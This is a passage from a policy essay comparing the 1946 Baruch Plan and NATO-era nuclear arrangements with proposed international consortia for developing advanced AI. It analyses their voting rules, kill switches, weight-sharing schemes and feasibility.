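But joint ownership would also have put dangerous plants in countries that had none. Presenting the American plan to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch acknowledged that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would have lengthened breakout time for the United States, which already had bombs, and shortened it for many other countries. The year of warning would also have been useful only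 if other states were ready to act on it, and the board had not said how they should.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman had chosen Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, partly because Congress trusted him. Baruch set out the American proposal on June 14 in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but added punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself or an ally from punishment. Baruch argued that a bomb could be ready before a long debate was over.

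The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that their groups unanimously opposed it as unworkable. They saw their own plan as a warning system. One of them imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" throwing out the Authority's staff and seizing its plant. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb, and during that time the other members would go to war with conventional weapons, attacking the plant first.

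The ban on vetoes probably did more harm than good. A Security Council vote could not make any state willing to fight the Soviet Union, even if it made punishment lawful. Even with the veto, other states could still claim a right of self-defence under the UN Charter, and an American memorandum suggested defining an armed attack broadly enough to cover some preparations for atomic war. The United States had insisted on a veto when it helped to found the United Nations, because it would not let other states send its troops into action.

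Baruch also weakened the board's central idea. Mining executives told him that international ownership would upset wages and be very hard to manage, and his advisers disliked its effect on private business. He therefore proposed giving the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vague word that could allow supervised national mines. This was easier for mining countries to accept, but a new mine would no longer have been an automatic sign of cheating.

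### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 by proposing a treaty under which states would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would pass laws to punish violators. Gromyko also proposed a committee to study ways of checking compliance, but the system of control would come only after the ban, and the veto would stay. At that time the ban would have disarmed only the United States, with no system to stop anyone else from building a bomb.

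In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals, as a whole and in part. That same month the United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini, in the Pacific, which did not help its case. The commission then turned to its scientists, who deliberately left politics out and reported in the autumn that they saw no technical reason control would be impossible. The Soviet member called their findings hypothetical because they relied on limited information, most of it from the United States.

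The Soviet position moved a little over the next few weeks. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country looked as if it opposed verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In later talks, Soviet delegates accepted periodic inspections but refused to let inspectors stay in the country permanently. According to Wu, American officials thought such inspections amounted to little more than checking the books.

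At the end of December 1946, the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved very little, since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Council sent the matter back for more work, and in May 1948 the commission admitted it was deadlocked. The United Nations suspended the talks in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

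### Why the plan failed

Some accounts of the failure emphasize Soviet distrust. The Soviet Union was extremely secretive, and foreign staff might have discovered both its military strengths and how much damage the war had done. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in countries' internal affairs. If distrust was the main cause, the failure counts against joint ownership itself, because the Authority's managers, unlike visiting inspectors, would have stayed and run part of the economy. The board had hoped that helpful engineers would cause less resentment than police, but the Soviet government gave no sign of agreeing.

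A second explanation for the plan's failure is the American terms. The Authority would have begun by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, while the United States kept its bombs and plants until some later stage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during this transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position, and Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion. Wu finds that American officials gave little thought to what the Soviet Union might accept. The vote of ten to none also gave Moscow reason to expect to be outnumbered in any new body.

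On this view a fairer consortium might have had a chance, and some weak evidence supports that. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought the United States should have explored what this meant. Doing so might have turned an argument about the veto into an easier one about the new body's powers.

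The order of the steps was a problem even for negotiators acting in good faith. As *The Manhattan Project* explains, the United States wanted agreement on controls before it gave up any bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before it would seriously discuss controls. The United States did not want to disarm first because it had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance the large Soviet army. The Soviet Union did not want to accept controls first because it had no way to make the Americans keep a promise to disarm at an unspecified date.

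The Chemical Weapons Convention later solved a similar problem by having members destroy their stocks in stages, but the United States and Russia both had stocks to destroy. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so equal cuts were impossible. This difficulty has little to do with joint ownership, and the Soviet Union's proposed prohibition treaty faced it too.

Finally, the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb. Holloway dates Stalin's crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Some American officials thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, although the scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had said three or four. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. If so, we can learn very little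 about joint ownership from the plan's failure, because Stalin would have refused any plan that stopped him from building a bomb.

This last explanation has the best evidence, since both Soviet documents and the recollection of Gromyko, the main Soviet negotiator, support it. But it does not clear the Americans of blame. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, and the US Department of Energy's history of *international control* records that both countries continued their weapons programmes during the talks. A better offer in 1945 might have changed Stalin's mind, though nothing in the cables suggests it.

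Even if both governments had agreed, the Authority would have faced technical problems. Wu points out that 25 years later, nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice, which undermines the board's reason for letting nations run power reactors. Prospectors also found uranium where nobody in 1946 had expected it, so the Authority would have had many more deposits to own and watch.

### Where AI differs from atomic energy

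*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that even the differences between the two technologies can be informative, because we can learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. This is a reply to critics, who often object that the technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful. The 1946 plan is a good test because the board explained which facts it relied on.

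Most importantly, the plan relied on the fact that atomic energy requires uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron". The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, and several of the proposals in Hatz's review would control chips much as governments control nuclear material. But private companies already own large numbers of chips, and better methods keep reducing how many a developer needs. Better bomb designs can also save some uranium or plutonium, but every bomb needs at least one of them.

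Commercial value also makes joint ownership harder. In 1946 nobody depended on atomic power, and the US government controlled the plants that the Authority would have taken over. AI already has uses across the economy, and private firms do much of the research. A consortium would have to buy out those firms or take away their most advanced work. Baruch retreated from full ownership because of mining companies, even though uranium was a minor product for them, and AI companies would have much more to lose. The board's list of safe activities also has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a general-purpose model can do both harmless and dangerous work.

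The ease of copying AI models weakens the analogy most. A state that seized one of the Authority's plants would have needed a year to build a useful number of bombs. A state that steals a finished AI model can use it as soon as it has enough chips to run it. The owner may not notice the theft, since the original is still there, whereas a careful plant manager has some chance of noticing missing plutonium. Giving each member of a consortium its own copy would preserve a balance between them, as the spread of plants was meant to do, but it would also give thieves more targets, and nobody would get a year's warning. Hatz cites work by Ord (2022) on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its heavy security.

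AI is the easier case in one respect. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, but both it and China can build advanced AI, so they could give up dangerous work in matching steps. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The MIRI team estimates that China could catch up in about six months, which suggests that the United States would have less to give up than it did in 1946.

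## Consortia proposed for advanced AI

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed consortia to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all economically useful human work. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, such a body would do the most dangerous work itself and keep everyone else out of it. Its supporters mainly want to avoid losing control of AI or letting one country dominate the world. They also expect a consortium to build fewer weapons than a national project would.

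### Why a consortium might build fewer weapons

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that countries pooling their resources might gain a longer lead over competitors than the United States would have alone. They would then face less pressure to develop dangerous military applications. A government with a two-year lead can leave a weapon unbuilt because it would have time to respond if a rival started on one, but it couldn't count on having that time with a two-month lead.

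Pooling computing power might not lengthen the American lead over China by much. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Adding those six countries' computing power to the American total would have raised it only from 4.7 to 5.0 times China's. A much longer lead would have to come from merging the chips of competing American companies, extra spending, or the allies' power to cut off China's supplies.

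Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might respond to a merger by combining its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China might also find it politically hard to slow down later, however long its lead.

The other argument is that no single government would control the AGI. Each member would fear what the others might do with it, so each would insist on checks. A leader who wanted to use it to rule without limits would need accomplices in other member governments. MacAskill thinks few leaders of democracies want that kind of power, so a majority of them is much less likely to want it than a single leader is.

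This second argument is better because it doesn't depend on the length of the lead. But by this argument, a consortium protects its members from one another more than it protects outsiders, because governments that distrust each other might still agree on a weapon to use against China.

Joint ownership does not guarantee restraint, either, because whether a consortium would renounce weapons depends on its rules. Abecassis and colleagues propose a consortium of mid-sized powers without the United States or China, and they count stronger armed forces among its benefits. They object to relying on foreign models partly because the licence may forbid military use.

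### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early proposal for a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft treaty sets the same limit but makes no exception for an international laboratory. Under MAGIC, cloud-computing companies would refuse to host larger runs, and governments would check one another's enforcement. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and stop selling them to countries that did not join.

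The researchers at MAGIC would first try to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with a design they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific discoveries, perhaps in medicine, which members could share widely because copying them costs almost nothing.

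Security would be as strict as at a nuclear weapons site. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and staff would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and the threat of prison for leaks. The laboratory would need to be in a neutral country, such as Singapore. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, adds a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model, with regular drills to measure how long a shutdown takes.

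Any country could join the consortium, which conflicts with keeping its research secret. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore let many countries take part in the ban but limit the most sensitive research to carefully selected scientists. They also admit that a single laboratory might innovate more slowly than many competing ones.

The paper deliberately leaves out political feasibility. It also doesn't specify voting rules, so it is unclear whether a majority of members could order MAGIC to build a weapon, or whether a minority could stop them.

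### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's January 2026 design for an AGI consortium includes voting rules and a draft treaty. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. He expects many of the details to be wrong but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticize.

The consortium would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through Five Eyes. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries could buy shares, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

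Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MAGIC limit. Running at full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take nearly four months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The project would supervise the runs it permitted, to make sure that the new model could not do much of the work of AI research. It would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

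Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so the American government might seize it once AGI existed. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

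The newsletter edition of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret, but one holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six holders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Secret sharing protects a stored model better than one in use, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it.

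MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to let other governments switch off its data centres. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The allies could then reduce what an American government gained by a seizure, but could not stop it from using the American half of the chips.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap access to some of the models, trade in AI products and a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. This arrangement resembles the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the non-members would also own part of the enterprise.

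### What the design borrows from Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. It also needed other countries to host ground stations. It began negotiating with a small group of allies after August 1962, and they signed an interim agreement two years later.

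Members of Intelsat voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

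MacAskill copies Intelsat's weighted votes and its larger majority for important decisions. The United States initially needed about 31% of the other members' votes to pass an important decision at Intelsat, and it would need about the same proportion under his plan.

MacAskill also copies the idea of a temporary agreement. The allies accepted American control in 1964 partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks opened in 1969, and the new agreement, based on a compromise from Japan and Australia, took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company, and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. MacAskill's treaty would expire five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds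 that temporary terms matter more for such a project because it could turn into a world government.

The American government kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat, which is encouraging. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. AGI might widen the American lead, and the United States would then have less reason to give up votes. Intelsat is also a weak precedent for renouncing weapons, because armed forces built their own classified satellites.

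### Who could pass or block a decision

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be allocated in proportion to equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, while major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

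The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of about 1.9% each.

| In favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Two thirds of votes | Six founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | No | No |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | No | Yes |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | Passes | No | Yes |
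| United States and all buyers of shares | 75% | Passes | Yes | No |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Yes | Yes |

The United States could therefore decide every ordinary matter alone and block every major one. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the support of five other founders. The nine founders together could pass any decision, but they would clear the threshold for major ones by only a third of a percentage point. If one of the smaller founders disagreed, the others would need outside support to pass a major decision.

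The founders' test gives the allies their power to block major decisions. Any four of the eight could block one, even though those four might hold only 7.5% of the equity. Without the test, even all eight could not, because the United States could win with the votes of the countries that bought shares. But the test appears only in MacAskill's summary of the design. The draft treaty in his appendix requires two thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders separately.

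This omission matters more because companies would get no votes. If companies bought all the shares on sale, which make up 23% of the equity, only the other 77% would carry votes, and the United States' 52% of the equity would give it 67.5% of the vote. Its share of the vote would reach two thirds once companies held 22% of the equity. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. It could also do so at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on sale, unless the unsold shares counted in the total.

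The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case, companies would need to buy only 12 percentage points to give the United States two thirds of the vote.

Negotiators could prevent this by setting the voting threshold at two thirds of all equity, including nonvoting shares. If companies then held the full 23%, the United States would still need another 14.7 percentage points from other countries, and the eight smaller founders could block it by voting together. Writing the founders' test into the treaty would be simpler.

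### Would military use count as a major decision?

The major decisions listed in MacAskill's proposed treaty include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put on the rules that govern its behaviour, but not military use. The founders would presumably have to approve the deployment of a new model for an army, but the treaty does not clearly require a vote before an army uses a model already in service to choose targets or plan cyberattacks.

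Members could try to ban such uses, but the United States could defeat the ban whether it counted as an ordinary or a major decision, since the other members have only 48% of the votes. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem because an accused state has no vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection.

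MacAskill's draft does set some relevant limits, since its stated aim includes "preventing destructive or destabilising applications" and members promise to respect the sovereignty of countries in good standing. But a government could describe most weapons as defensive, and the other founders need American consent to prevent one from being built. A consortium meant to renounce weapons would do better to forbid military use from the start and make any exception a major decision, so that the United States would need the agreement of five other founders to build a weapon.

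### Limiting only the most dangerous capabilities

A consortium that controls all large training runs also stops outsiders from building useful AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests a narrower monopoly. It would cover only training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power and aim at a dangerous capability, such as designing pathogens or automating AI research and chip design.

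Automated AI research worries him most. If AI could improve itself without waiting for human researchers, progress might speed up so much that a small lead became decisive. People would also have little time to learn to control the new systems or negotiate over them.

Meanwhile, governments would speed up helpful capabilities with grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments. MacAskill's examples include forecasting, policy advice and finding agreements that benefit both sides. A country might even want its rivals to have AI good at finding such agreements. Companies would keep most of their market, and countries outside the project would have less reason to start their own.

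The difficulty is deciding which training runs to forbid. One reader asked MacAskill how anyone would define AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. Much of that research is programming and running experiments, so a model good at ordinary software work may already be good at AI research. Someone could also train a permitted model further until it had a forbidden capability. MacAskill says this second problem might prove too hard to solve.

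He replies to the first by comparing the rule to the law against financial fraud, which works without defining every fraud exactly. Only a few companies can afford runs above the limit, so inspectors could test each model during training and even work inside the company. The comparison is reasonable for companies, which fear prosecution and can make money from permitted models. It is less reassuring about governments, because a defence ministry may want a forbidden capability and its wishes may carry the most weight with its government.

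His list of dangers also leaves out most weapons. A model that guides drones or selects targets would be legal if it could not automate AI research or help create something as catastrophic as an engineered pathogen.

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognizable, for instance with watermarks or special hardware. They propose this because outsiders struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI. The cartel could make a later promise to limit weapons easier to check, though it would not limit them by itself.

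### A coal and steel community for computing power

Another proposal from 2026 is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951, France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a shared High Authority. Any new war between them would depend on those industries. The 2026 proposal would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote sites and place them under a similar executive. Its officials could act quickly, but governments could overrule some of their decisions and a parliament could dismiss them.

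This plan would make it easier to stop dangerous work than MacAskill's would. Perhaps 30% of the members, voting together, could switch off chips remotely. The organisation would also monitor how people used its models, so it could notice someone designing a weapon with a model that had passed every test. It would share out computing power partly by population and need. As a last resort, a state that thought someone had captured the organisation could attack its sites with missiles, which is one reason to put the sites far from cities.

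These powers suit a body meant to prevent weaponisation, but they make the plan much harder to adopt. West Germany joined the Coal and Steel Community partly to escape Allied controls on its heavy industry. By contrast, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and nobody was restricting how much it could build. If the major powers do not agree in time, the proposal's fallback is an American-led alliance of democracies.

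### Bureaucracy and secrecy

A consortium could be slow, and might then lose the lead its supporters rely on. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes that the allies have influence over only a few decisions while the United States runs everything else. This would probably work, but each decision left to the United States alone, while making the project faster, weakens the claim that no single government would control the result.

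Abecassis and colleagues would instead let governments supervise appointed leaders who run the project day to day. That keeps any one member from dominating but gives those leaders more power.

More members also means more people who could leak or steal a model. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. MacAskill's choice of Five Eyes countries, which already protect one another's secrets, helps, but four of his nine founding countries are outside that arrangement.

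Merging the Western projects could also make theft harder, because there would be fewer systems to defend and more money to defend each one. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that a single project would be a more valuable target and might provoke more serious attacks. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### China and the rest of the world

A consortium of American allies would leave the main rivalry in place. MacAskill lists this as a drawback of his plan, since a global project under the United Nations would be more likely to include China. He still prefers the smaller group because he thinks a global project would be less feasible, would make more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could stall in the Security Council.

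Belfield expects China to stay out even of an agency that only set standards and inspected data centres. His reasons are the general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and American fears of espionage. All three apply more strongly to a body that builds AGI.

MacAskill would invite China to buy shares, but the shares would give it little power. Even if China bought the entire 23% and won over every country in good standing, it would have 33% of the votes, just short of the third it would need to block a major decision. China could reasonably conclude that the project existed to keep it behind.

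Most of humanity would also have little say. The founders have less than a tenth of the world's people but would hold 67% of the equity. Countries in good standing would split 10%, half of it equally and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1% of the total equity. Only countries that had made more than 1% of the investment would get board seats, so a country that relied on its free share would not have one.

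MacAskill calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. This defence is fair if the project would otherwise be purely American, but weaker if the alternative is several competing companies under regulation. Forethought's own researchers thought in 2024 that merging the Western projects was probably harmful because it would concentrate power. MacAskill has become more hesitant since he first wrote his proposal. He now thinks AI may improve itself less explosively than he feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make it safe.

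### Why would Washington join?

The United States already leads in AI, so it would need a reason to share control. MacAskill's first reason is that other countries would share the cost, which he expects to reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, which at their growth rate would become about $38 billion in 2030. American companies could pay that without foreign help. The savings would also be modest, because non-members would get 10% of the equity free. If all the shares on sale were sold, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost for 52% of the equity.

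Recruiting talent is a better reason to form a consortium. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Some of them might refuse to help one country dominate the world but agree to work for a group of democracies.

The allies' greatest strength is the chip industry. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company, and that these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The allies could promise the project first access to new chips, or threaten to withhold the machines that make them. Stockpiling would not protect the United States for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. But a stockpile would need to last only until AGI arrived. Taiwan, the country with the most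 leverage, is also not among MacAskill's proposed founders.

MacAskill also mentions harsher threats, including selling to China, building a rival AGI, and attacking American data centres. The consortium proposed by Abecassis and colleagues could make the threat of a rival project more believable. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and that whoever built it could overpower everyone else. The same belief would make the United States more reluctant to share. His best answer is that his proposal would leave the United States in control of nearly everything. The allies would have to decide whether gaining a few vetoes was worth giving up their own projects.

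## The case for a NATO-style alliance: protection in exchange for restraint

In a NATO-style alliance, the strongest members keep the dangerous weapon under their own command and promise to defend the members that go without it. They share much less than they would in MacAskill's consortium, which would give American allies part ownership of the technology. Supporters argue that many states want such a weapon because they fear a rival that has one, so a reliable protector removes their main reason to build it. The alliance also stays strong enough to deter outsiders, so it doesn't need rivals to promise restraint.

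Gan's game gives a rough idea of how reliable the protector must be. If a rival builds the weapon, a state that also builds it gets a payoff of 1.0. If the state holds back while a protector builds, the chance of catastrophe is still 40%, but the state saves most of the cost. Its payoff is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 1.6 if the protector secures its usual half of strategic control, and 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4 if the protector abandons the state. Holding back is therefore better if the state thinks its protector is more likely than not to keep the promise. But protection doesn't reduce the 3.2 that a state could get by building alone, so it restrains frightened states but not ambitious ones.

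NATO as a whole has not renounced nuclear weapons. Of its 32 members, 29 have done so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the United States, Britain and France keep theirs. NATO's published policy is that "as long as nuclear weapons exist, it will remain a nuclear alliance".

### West Germany's promise in 1954

West Germany is the best example of a state that gave up weapons as it entered an alliance. In 1954 it had no army, and the United States, Britain and France still had occupation powers there. The Americans wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union, but the French feared a rearmed Germany. The first plan was a joint European army. A British minister told Parliament in March that, under this plan, nobody could make atomic weapons in West Germany without unanimous approval (Hansard, 1954). The French parliament rejected the joint army in August.

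Nine governments met in London a month later and agreed on a replacement. In the final act of the Nine-Power Conference (1954), Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. In return, the occupation would end and West Germany would join both NATO and the Brussels Treaty, a West European pact that automatically committed its members to aid one another. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most Brussels Treaty members except in an overseas emergency.

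The bargain also included controls. A new agency would check budgets and statistics and visit sites. NATO's supreme commander, who has always been an American, would decide with each government where to base allied forces on the continent, and most of those forces could not fight there without his consent. The three Western powers added that a government would lose its right to protection if it used force in breach of the UN Charter and threatened the alliance's unity or defensive purpose.

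Adenauer also gave up long-range missiles, large warships and strategic bombers. The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) let the treaty's members lift these limits by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. The protocol has no such procedure for atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

West Germany's main promise, made in 1954, was only that it would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its own soil. *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* (Krieger 1995) describes a secret French offer, made around the end of 1956, to develop and produce nuclear warheads together. The promise would have allowed this if the work took place outside West Germany. Charles de Gaulle ended the scheme after returning to power in 1958. The promise also left the West German army free to prepare to fire American nuclear weapons, and that same year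 the defence minister went to Washington to order launchers for them.

The promise also did not bind West Germany's allies, so Britain and France could still make all the weapons that Adenauer had given up. The protocol let the members decide by majority vote how many such weapons a producer could keep on the European mainland, but France never accepted a limit on its nuclear force.

How freely West Germany made the promise is debatable. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that it was "a voluntary act", according to Hansard (1954). A 1954 newsreel in the Learning on Screen archive reported that the French prime minister had insisted on restrictions. Both accounts can be true, since Adenauer chose to accept terms that he knew France would demand.

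West Germany never built any of these weapons, which supports the case for an alliance. But other pressures also discouraged it from building them. The Soviet Union strongly opposed a nuclear West Germany, and by the 1960s so did the United States and Britain. Krieger concludes that the West Germans never sought an independent arsenal and never could have. He also thinks that fear of a weaker American guarantee made the French offer attractive. As Soviet missiles became able to reach American cities, Germans had more reason to doubt that an American president would start a nuclear war to defend them.

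Later treaties filled the gaps in the 1954 promise. In 1975 West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons from anyone. The 1990 treaty that allowed German unification repeated and widened the renunciation. These commitments still stand, although members began to leave the original agreement in 2010, according to the entry for *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954) in Britain's treaty register.

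### Ukraine's assurances in 1994

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons without joining an alliance. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

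Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. It could veto any action in the Security Council. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but did not send troops to fight.

Under NATO's founding treaty, an attack on one member is an attack on all, but each member decides how to respond, taking "such action as it deems necessary". West Germany's main advantage over Ukraine was that allied soldiers were stationed there, under a joint command with plans to defend it. A Soviet invasion would have killed Americans and Britons in the first hours.

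Ukraine's experience may lead other governments to conclude that a state should not disarm in return for promises that nobody has prepared to carry out. It does not prove that Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to take control of the weapons and maintain them, probably under sanctions.

### Who controls NATO's nuclear bombs

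American nuclear weapons began arriving in Europe in September 1954, the month the London conference opened. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, some allies now supply aircraft and crews for American bombs. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (Höller, 2026) lists Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey as hosts. The word "sharing" is misleading in peacetime, because the United States owns and guards the bombs and keeps what NATO calls "absolute control and custody" of them.

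Electronic locks help enforce that control. In 1960 American legislators toured bases in Europe and worried that little more than a lone American sentry stood between an allied crew and a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. They make it very hard for a host government, a disobedient crew or a thief to use a stolen bomb quickly, but they do not restrain the United States, which has the codes.

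Allies take part in nuclear decisions through the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in 1966. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, every member except France belongs to it, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. Defence ministers discuss policy, plans, exercises and the safety of the weapons, and decide by consensus. The United States chairs the senior advisory body that prepares much of this work. Among the other members, those that host nuclear bombs have particular influence in the discussions, according to *NATO Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

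Consensus on policy is very different from a shared decision to use a weapon.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| NATO's nuclear policy | Every member except France |
| A NATO mission with an American bomb on an allied aircraft | The Nuclear Planning Group, the US president and the country supplying the aircraft |
| An American strike outside NATO's command | The US president |
| A British strike | The British prime minister |
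| A French strike | The French president |

NATO allies can influence the plans for a nuclear strike and keep themselves out of it, but they cannot stop the United States from carrying one out. A host government can refuse to let its aircraft fly, and under NATO's formal procedure any member of the planning group could hold up a NATO mission. But the president could still order a strike with American bombers or submarines. Since 1962 the United States has promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons, but only if time and circumstances permit.

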